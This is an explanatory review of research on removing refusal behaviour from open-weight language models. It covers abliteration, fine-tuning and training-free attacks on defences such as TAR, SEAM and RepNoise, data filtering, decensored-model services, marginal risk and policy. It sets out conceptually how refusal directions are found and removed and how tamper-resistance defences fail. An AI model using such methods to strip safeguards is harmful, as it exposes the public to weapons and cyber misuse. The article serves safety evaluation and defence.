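Dombrowski and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly because models rarely refuse them. They attribute this to the questions being harmless, but the format matters at least as much, because they read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly, which produces an answer even from a model that was about to refuse.

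In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from the WMDP questions and reworded those that didn't make sense without them. They put each open question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. Both models refused some of the open questions, Llama considerably more often. With the options present, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open attempts. They also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on ones they had never refused.

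The researchers then estimated the model's next-token prediction at each layer. With open questions, the probability of a word that begins a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11 in Llama. With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became much more probable between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero throughout. At layer 11, the activations had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.04 for multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for open versions of the same questions and about 0.03 for ordinary harmless prompts.

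To test whether choosing a letter was suppressing the refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten of the attention components that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random components in the same layers had almost no effect. The suppression is real but small, since the model would still usually have chosen a letter. The evidence from Qwen was weaker. Further tests traced the suppression to the instruction to answer with a letter.

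If the multiple-choice format bypasses refusal, safety-gap tests that use it can compare a model's knowledge before and after removal without refusals distorting the first score. Refusals did distort that score on OpenAI's written questions about biological threats, which the released gpt-oss refused to answer. But a multiple-choice score can't show whether a model's safeguards work, and a decensored model that keeps its score may still be unable to write a correct answer without seeing the options. Epifantsev and colleagues checked the open answers only for refusal phrases, not for accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model that picks the right option could also answer without the options.

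## Whether newer models and built-in defences resist removal

Most of the studies that showed refusals are easy to remove used models from 2023 to 2025. The developer of one removal method has since reported that removing a refusal direction works easily on older models but often fails on the latest ones. If so, ordinary progress in training may be making refusals harder to remove. Young tested the claim in November 2026 and found that it held for some models but not others.

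### Five pairs of releases

Young compared five pairs of models, each with a newer model released 9 to 23 months after the older one. He edited both models in each pair with the same methods. Most of these remove one or more refusal directions, but one uses optimisation without estimating a direction.

An automated search tried 100 versions of each edit on each model. By a fixed rule, it selected the version that left the fewest refusals on a set of practice prompts, among those within a fixed limit on first-token KL divergence. The selected models then received 972 other harmful prompts, and a judge model, WildGuard, labelled the refusals. By Young's definition, removal is harder on a newer model if more refusals remain after the same effort.

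The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages several methods.

| Pair | Before removal | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
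| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer training does not consistently make refusal harder to remove. The last two columns are positive for some model pairs and kinds of edit and negative for others. The first column matters too, because a newer model may refuse more before any edit. The newer Mistral model initially refused 17.9 points more often than its predecessor, but the difference vanished after the edit.

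The OLMo pair is the clearest case of resistance. The two originals refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after direction-based removal. Young mentions a possible reason from a study of a much smaller OLMo model, in which training on refusals with more varied openings made refusal harder to suppress with a single direction. He didn't measure this in his own models. The judge, WildGuard, could be a source of error because its developer also made both OLMo models, but a second judge from another company still found a difference of 32.3 points.

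### Chance, prompts and effort

The search is partly random, so two searches on the same model can produce different edits. Young repeated all ten searches on the smallest pair of models with a new random seed. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. For the optimisation-based method, the difference between the older and newer model was 14.2 points with one seed and zero with the other.

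From these repeats he estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single search. A comparison between two models involves two searches, so its standard deviation is

9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points

A difference then has to exceed about 26 points to be more than two standard deviations from zero. Only 5 of the 16 differences for individual methods in the four larger pairs do. Averaging over methods reduces the noise, so the OLMo difference of 36.9 points is still distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 22.1 to 51.7. When Young assumed instead that random variation is smaller near 0% and 100%, the OLMo difference was the only unadjusted one in the larger pairs, averaged by type of edit, that remained distinguishable from zero. Both calculations use estimates of random variation from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, because he searched each larger model only once.

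Auditors could also reach opposite conclusions depending on which prompts they used. The Gemma figure of +4.7 points combines a rise of 49.3 points on 200 prompts about malicious code with a fall of 6.8 points on 772 prompts from public collections.

The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but the results only show which models are harder to change within that budget. Young also tested some abliterated models that other people had already published. One was a version of Olmo 3.1, the newer model in the pair with the clearest resistance. It refused only 0.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 10.8% for the best result from Young's own search, and its average benchmark score was within a point of the original's. However, the published edit moved the model further from the original than Young's best edit did.

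This is why Young answers "not uniformly" to the question in his title, whether abliteration is getting harder. The pairs also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the study can't show that better safety training caused the resistance where it appeared. The study doesn't test fine-tuning, which people can still use when an edit doesn't work.

### Protecting the refusal signal

Other researchers have trained models specifically to withstand abliteration. Chat models tend to refuse in short, nearly identical sentences, and Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one easily found direction. They therefore trained models to write longer refusals, which start with a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refuse, then give an ethical explanation.

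They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 such refusals written by GPT-4o and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers. Then they abliterated both the original and the defended versions and asked each one 550 harmful questions. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Original, before and after the edit | Defended, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 to 20.7 | 100.0 to 92.7 |
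| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 to 15.1 | 100.0 to 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 to 13.6 | 100.0 to 96.7 |

The defence itself lowered scores on the MMLU exam by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliterating the defended models lowered the Llama model's score by another 4.6 points and the smallest Qwen model's by another 5.2. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the model's other functions, so removing it harms them too.

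Their evidence for that mechanism is weaker than their refusal-rate results. They measured the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the edit shrank it less in defended models. But the distance alone can't explain the difference in refusals. The defended Llama model started with a smaller distance than the original and still had a smaller one after the edit (61.0, compared with 83.3), yet it refused more than four times as often.

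The scoring may also overstate how well the defence works. A judge model sorted answers into safe and unsafe, and every safe answer counted as a refusal. An edited model that wrote the neutral overview but didn't refuse could therefore have counted as a success for the defence. The test covered only one family of edits, so it doesn't show whether the training spread refusal through the network or only hid it from the usual method of finding it.

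Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, took a different route and trained models to refuse while part of the refusal signal was missing. Their method, DeepRefusal, finds the refusal direction r once, before training. During fine-tuning, it then removes that direction from the activations h at random layers and token positions:

h′ = h − Q × M × r(r·h)

Q is 1 if the training software has picked that layer, and M is 1 if it has picked that position. Otherwise they are 0. The software removes the direction only where both are 1. Each is 1 with probability p, so a p of 0.5, for instance, would remove the direction from a quarter of the places where it could occur. The model still has to produce the refusal, so it learns to rebuild the signal from what remains. Some training examples begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which also counters shallow alignment.

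In tests on four families of models and six attacks, Xie and colleagues report that this training cut attack success by about 95% with little loss of ability. They do not cover fine-tuning attacks. They also tried recalculating the direction during training, but the results were unstable. The finished model was therefore trained to refuse without its original direction, but not necessarily without whatever direction replaced it. Young cites a study in which similar training moved one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal signal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions. If that is common, such training may move the weakness and leave the model almost as exposed as before.

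Other defences try to mislead attackers who are looking for the refusal signal. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) argues that most existing methods require a separate training run for every model, and proposes a defence for models that are already trained. The defence adds false directions that corrupt the comparison between harmful and harmless activations. According to Young, this cut the success rate of one attack on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. He also describes a 2026 defence by Mark Russinovich that lets attackers remove refusals but makes the model then give false answers to most hazardous requests. Any test that only counts refusals would wrongly record such an attack as a success.

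These percentages come from different models, attacks and judges, so they don't show which defence is strongest. *INSEP* (2026), which adds another defence against abliteration, tabulates the attacks that each earlier defence's own paper tested. Young worries more generally that a defence built around how people estimate a refusal direction may lose its value against removal methods that don't estimate one, such as his own optimisation-based method.

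### Making harmful fine-tuning fail

Protecting a direction does little against someone who retrains the model. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by rehearsing the attack during training. The fullest independent examination is by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In the version they studied, TAR first scrambles the model's internal representations of dangerous text by pushing them towards random vectors. It then simulates harmful fine-tuning over and over, checks how harmful the model has become each time, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. Training lowers

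average of harm(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ × loss on ordinary text

where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and λ sets how much ordinary performance counts. Ordinary safety training lowers only harm(θ), the harm before anyone attacks. A model can do very well on that measure while a few steps of fine-tuning would still make it harmful.

SEAM, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, lets the harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes it ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain it in terms of gradients. A gradient records how the loss would change with each weight, and a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Let g₁ be the gradient for harmful answers and g₂ the gradient for ordinary ones. A harmful step of size η changes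 the loss on ordinary answers by approximately

−η × (g₁·g₂)

The gradients of the harmful loss (g₁) and the ordinary loss (g₂) may normally point in similar directions, in which case g₁·g₂ is positive and a step that lowers the harmful loss doesn't make ordinary answers worse. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. As an invented example, take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). A step of size 0.1 against g₁ lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. An attacker who keeps taking such steps should end up with a model that no longer refuses but has lost the ability to give useful answers.

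The approximation is accurate only for small steps near the released weights. Gradients change as the attacker moves the weights further, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the trap will keep working. TAR has a similar problem because its training can include only some of the attacks people might try.

### How a small change reverses a durability claim

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks. They used it mainly to suppress weapons-related knowledge and measured success with the WMDP questions, on which a model without that knowledge should score about 25%.

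Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks on the official TAR model, five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the reruns, but the best of the five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. An attacker can keep the best result, so a defence that usually works can still fail to protect the model.

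They found the same problem with RepNoise, another defence, which pushes a model's representations of harmful content towards noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When they shuffled the order of the examples, the protected model became about as harmful as the unprotected one in some runs.

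Small differences in training software and settings also changed the outcomes, as did the format of the test questions. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing in the standard format, which compares the probabilities of four letters, but above 45% in another format, in which the researchers read its full answers. An updated version no longer had this weakness, but it had become reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

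Averages can hide failures of this kind. The original TAR paper reported the mean over all 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. Two of the 28 largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks left a model's score at 25% and two raised it to 60%. The mean would be 27.5%, which would make the defence look successful, even though anyone who chose one of those two attacks would have recovered most of the knowledge.

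Qi and colleagues also doubt that either TAR or RepNoise removes knowledge. After further training on harmless material, both models regained much of what they had supposedly lost. If the knowledge had really gone, data that didn't contain it could not have restored it. This is a strong argument, and it suggests that both defences block access to knowledge that stays in the weights, much as ordinary safety training does.

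The defences still have some value, because they may make removal harder for an attacker or prevent a company from removing safeguards by accident when it adapts a model. Qi and colleagues compare the kind of claim they would accept to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a defence is durable should likewise specify which kinds of change and how much effort it covers.

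### Attacks that the training did not cover

If the knowledge is still in the weights, an attacker may not need to fine-tune. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested defended models against simple attacks that involve no training. Attack success rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The paper by Kuo and colleagues, which appears to be the full version, puts the maximum at 96%.

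Kuo and colleagues trained TAR and SEAM versions of several small models and tested them on three collections of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter SEAM model answered at most 2% of the requests in each collection before the attacks, and at least 73% after the more effective attack. The TAR models generally resisted the attacks better, though they also answered more requests afterwards.

The figures for TAR need some caution. On one collection, the defended model already answered 29% of the requests before any attack, so "under 10%" isn't true of every case. Two tables in the paper give 33% and 77% for what seems to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, which favours the attacker, although they found that far fewer attempts were often enough. And they trained TAR to preserve refusals, although its creators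 had claimed only marginal success at this, according to Qi and colleagues. These details can't explain the result for SEAM, which is far too large.

Both defences prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning, which probably explains why they do less against other changes. Kuo and colleagues propose adding simulated abliteration to the training, which lowered attack success by 10% to 20%. This approach helps when the defender has anticipated the attack. The defences also tended to make models worse at following ordinary instructions, so each addition to the training may make a model less useful to ordinary users.

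### Keeping the knowledge out

Developers can avoid much of this contest between attackers and defenders by removing dangerous material from the pretraining text, so that the model never learns it. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. Filtering lowers accuracy, whereas refusal training lowers compliance, which an attacker can cheaply raise again.

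Suppose one model answers 80% of dangerous questions correctly, after a correction for guessing, and a filtered model answers 5% correctly. Both initially comply with 5% of requests. Effective capability, the compliance rate multiplied by accuracy, is then 0.04 for the first model and 0.0025 for the filtered one. Removing all refusals raises these figures to 0.80 and 0.05. Abliteration works equally well on both models, but the filtered model then gives mostly confident wrong answers.

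*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of this idea, used a multi-stage filter to remove text relevant to biological threats from the training data, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of such threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. When fine-tuned on text about biological threats, they showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after pretraining had withstood.

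If dangerous knowledge was filtered out of a model's training data, someone who wants a dangerous answer has to supply that knowledge, which takes far more than the ten examples that undid much of Llama-2's safety training. TAR and RepNoise failed under unrelated training, but at least in principle, such training can't restore what a model never learned.

### The limits of filtering

*Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when it is in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Anyone who runs a downloaded model decides which documents and tools it gets. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest that tool access matters, because Wallace and colleagues attributed much of the improvement in biology to a web browser. The user still has to find good sources, but a model that reads and explains them well may be a considerable help.

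A model can also gain knowledge from later training. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* was extensive compared with earlier tests, but its 300 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used for pretraining. A well-funded group that had the missing documents could train for much longer, which OpenAI did not try in its tests of gpt-oss.

Deciding what to remove from the training data is also hard, because a model may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using models of 135 million parameters and an invented world of drugs and their effects. The training text was allowed to state that a certain drug leads to heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but filtering removed every example that answered the reverse question of which drug to use to cause heart failure.

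The models refused direct requests for harmful answers but had still learned to produce them. One attack that left the weights unchanged got a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and the rate was 43.2% after fine-tuning on harmless data. A stricter filter that removed every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

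In this artificial world, reversing a single statement is enough to turn a safe fact into a dangerous one. Making a weapon takes many steps and practical skill, so inferring the missing information would probably be much harder for a real model. But a larger model can also reason much better than one with 135 million parameters. The experiment shows why removing only explicit instructions may not be enough, though it doesn't establish how strict a real filter must be.

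Filtering can also remove knowledge that legitimate users need. A doctor needs to know which drugs are dangerous together, and a vaccine researcher needs to know how a pathogen spreads. *Deep Ignorance* found no loss on unrelated abilities, but gaps would show up first for people who work close to the filtered subject, and general benchmarks contain few of their questions. These users could restore some of the missing material through the prompt or by fine-tuning, but anyone else could use the same methods to get around the filter.

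Li and colleagues propose keeping more of the data and inserting a short safety judgment after each passage of the pretraining text, so that the model learns to check what it writes. In the invented world, this cut the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%. But they assumed attackers could reach the model only through a company's service. Someone who downloads the model can try to remove the habit of checking, as with any other trained behaviour. Safety measures in pretraining may also strengthen refusal itself. Young cites a study of one 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version with the full set of such measures was the most robust to abliteration, though a single small model is weak evidence.

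Filtering suits specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. It would do less to prevent insults or fraudulent emails, which require only ordinary language, or hacking, which draws on the same skills as legitimate programming. It also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect a model that is already public.

A developer could use the same kind of filter on subjects that aren't dangerous, such as to keep accounts of the Tiananmen Square protests out of a model's training data. Casademunt and colleagues could recover facts from censored Qwen models because the models had learned them in pretraining. If a developer had filtered those facts out, ending the censorship would require teaching the model the history from outside sources. A test that only counted refusals would not show that anything was missing.

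## Who uses decensored models and how others have responded

Developers can't add defences to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and decensored copies are now common. WXXI News reported that Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 by July. The July count also included models tagged "uncensored" or with the name of an abliteration tool, so the two totals don't show how fast the number grew between May and July.

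These counts are a poor measure of how much people use the models. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that many models on public sites are variants of a fairly small number of releases, and one person can post the same edit in several compressed versions. Orr (2026), who co-founded Alice, a company that sells AI security services, puts downloads of altered models in the millions in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*. But a download doesn't show that anyone ran the model, or why. People can run these models on their own computers without an internet connection, so the original developers never see the requests.

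### Anecdotes and documented cases

Many reports of misuse rely on what users say about themselves. WXXI News describes X users who claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack on a building with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's refusals, and another user recommended an abliteration tool. The forum exchange is good evidence that some criminals know about these tools. The chat-room claim doesn't establish that the person used such a model, that its answers were correct or that there was a plot.

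Other evidence is firmer but covers AI tools in general. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't isolate decensored models or show that any of the attacks would have failed without AI.

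Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers of decensored models aren't hypothetical, and cites tests in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. These tests measured what a model can do in a laboratory, and aren't a case of misuse. Misuse could still be widespread without being noticed, because private use leaves no record with a provider and prosecutions come months or years after the events.

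### A commercial service

People can now use a decensored model without downloading it. In September 2026 Abliteration, a Palo Alto company founded the year before, launched an edited version of GLM-5.3 that customers can use in a web browser or connect to their own software. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the company's claim that the original's reasoning and coding strengths "carry over unchanged". That would be unusual, since abliteration reduced the accuracy of reasoning models in earlier tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic made its own abliterated GLM-5.3 and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks, so a modest loss is more likely than a large one.

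The stated purpose of Abliteration.ai's uncensored model service is offensive security work, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. A co-founder identified as Devon said defenders need to reproduce what attackers do so that they can "move as fast as possible". The company told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also offers a moderation layer that customers can set up themselves, but had no robust identity checks at the time of the report.

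Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Some security firms value this access for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

Hosting lets people use models that are too large to run on their own computers. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, far too many for an ordinary laptop. Hosting also makes a model easier to regulate, because the company running it can log requests, block some of them and close accounts, which nobody can do for a private copy.

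### The case for access

Security testers have the most concrete complaint about refusals, because their legitimate work looks much like an attack. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers said it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable security models to organisations that register, but this helps a large security company more than a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Baptista and Chen (2026) report for Reuters that Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that smaller teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

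Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed an automated abliteration tool, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the present power structure will become permanent. His argument is strongest for political censorship. A user who wants an accurate account of the Tiananmen Square protests gains nothing from a refusal that serves the Chinese government, and the model's developer has little reason to offer an alternative.

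Researchers also need models that don't refuse, so that they can measure what a model knows about a dangerous subject. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, says police could use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks, though he also worries about their misuse.

Many of the usual arguments for open weights aren't specific to decensored models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, including private hosting and a stable model that no provider can change or withdraw. People already get those benefits from the original model, so the case for removing refusals has to rest on what the original refuses to do.

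### The case against

A determined expert can remove a model's refusals without help. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a large difference between criminals doing the work themselves and a public site distributing decensored models to everyone. Refusals may matter most for people with little skill or patience, who can avoid them by using a ready-made decensored model.

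The usual reply is that dangerous information is already on the internet. Tech Against Terrorism tested this claim as part of a pilot benchmark described in *Guardrails Under Test*. The benchmark graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism also had software agents run equivalent web searches, and compared the models' answers with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. For fifteen of the models, at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons went beyond the search results.

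This directly tests the search-engine objection, but a single answer was enough to put a model among the 15, and a better search might have found more. Only two of the 27 models had lost their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Many of the other 25 also gave dangerous help, so the benchmark is evidence as much about language models in general as about decensored ones.

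Hunter worries more about decensored models encouraging users than about the information they provide. He describes abliterated models that respond to talk of building a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and imagines the effect on someone with no other social contact. The concern is reasonable, though it is based on demonstrations rather than a study of users. Some parents have also accused mainstream chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. A company can respond by changing its chatbot, but a private copy of a decensored model keeps behaving the same way.

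The critics' strongest point is that nobody can undo a release if a model later turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. AISI notes that once developers publish weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

Andy Arditi, whose work led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether hosting sites should allow these models.

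### Marginal risk

Both sides often argue about total harm when the more useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with other tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

How much risk a new decensored model adds depends on what people would use instead. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of success with a search engine, 15% with the best decensored model already available and 18% with a new one. The new model adds 8 percentage points compared with the search engine but only 3 compared with the older model. If every developer compares a new model only with the best existing one, ten such releases could add 30 points without any of them looking important. OpenAI also raised this problem in its worst-case study.

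Another baseline is an ordinary model whose user lies about their purpose. In the terrorism benchmark, changing the stated reason from causing harm to doing research, while keeping the technical content the same, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Removing every refusal would therefore add at most 58 percentage points for a user willing to lie, compared with 83 for one who admits to a harmful purpose. A user who also tried jailbreaks would gain even less.

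Closed models complicate the comparison because they are more capable but their developers can monitor them. When a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, trusted defenders can use it to look for such flaws and fix them before an open model could give attackers the same ability without monitoring. Defenders have more time to do this if open models take longer to catch up.

Several organisations estimated this delay in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. AISI matched open models with closed ones that performed similarly on hacking tests, then counted the months between their releases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made similar comparisons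 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source | What it compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |

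AISI's short tasks test separate skills, while its main simulated attack has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No one actively defends the simulated network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in cyber capability appears to have narrowed, even though Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capability rose slightly.

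Some of these figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and argues that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

AISI also warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 matched it on one test about four months later. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. The figures come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had chosen to restrict access to its own model.

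For hacking, removing refusals may add less risk than publishing the weights. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but answered after a few repeated attempts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Abliteration changes little in a model that already rarely refuses. It makes a much bigger difference in biology, where the released gpt-oss refused nearly every question on one test.

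Not all of the added capability is harmful. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders can use an open model in the same way. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that security researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly people install the fixes, which these benchmarks don't measure.

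### Responses before the weights are public

Developers have the most control before they publish a model. They can remove the refusals themselves and measure what the model will then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Guardrails Under Test* calls for developers to test resistance to abliteration before every open release and estimates that a competent team could determine a frontier model's resistance in a few weeks. Toh and Jain argue that testing only the intact model isn't enough, because the results don't apply to the versions other people make from it.

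Government testers have had very little time to assess open-weight models before the weights are published. Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI assessed the hosted version with its safety training in place (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Such a test can inform the decision to publish the weights, but after publication it can only help defenders prepare.

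Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model in August, said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws but well short of the four to seven months in AISI's estimate. Z.ai also described systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a copy that someone runs privately.

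Toh and Jain propose a stricter system in which independent bodies assign models to three tiers. Small educational models would have open weights, more capable research models might require registration, and the most capable models would never be available to download. A model with removable safeguards would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move to a more restricted tier until its developer had better evidence. Since researchers have removed the safeguards of almost every open model they have seriously tried to change, this rule could restrict far more models than the proposal's emphasis on the most capable ones suggests. The system would also need the cooperation of every country with a capable developer.

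### Responses after the weights are public

Hosting platforms can make decensored models harder to find. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but it left up other models with similar descriptions and didn't tell Stokel-Walker why. The policy depends on what a model is designed for, but abliteration makes a model answer both poison-control questions and questions about how to poison someone. Under a strict reading, Hugging Face would therefore remove only models with incriminating descriptions, and their makers could rewrite the descriptions.

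A US congressman said this software was available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU (2026), in its copy of the NPR report, notes that Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub are not black markets. Both are mainstream companies that can change their rules. Stricter rules would probably put off casual users but would not affect copies on private computers. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available if platforms remove abliterated models.

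Identity checks can cover people who use a hosted service, but not those who run smaller models on a laptop. *Guardrails Under Test* argues for legal duties on inference providers, the companies that run models for customers. These duties would matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for home equipment, so most people who wanted a decensored version would have to use a provider. But the article warns that a provider could operate from a country with permissive laws.

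US federal law imposed few limits on decensored models when Abliteration launched its service. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models before release and a classified process for measuring their hacking ability. Gizmodo reports that the resulting framework exempts open-source models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. In 2024, a US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if they became more capable.

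The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic, or large-scale, risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Abliteration involves no training, so a copy decensored this way has the same training total as the original and falls on the same side of the threshold. The duties of whoever made the edit are a separate legal question.

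A law could require a company in Palo Alto to check its customers' identities or stop selling access. It could also require developers within its jurisdiction to test their models before publishing them. It would have much less effect on GLM-5.3, because the developer is in China and anyone who wanted the weights has had time to copy them.
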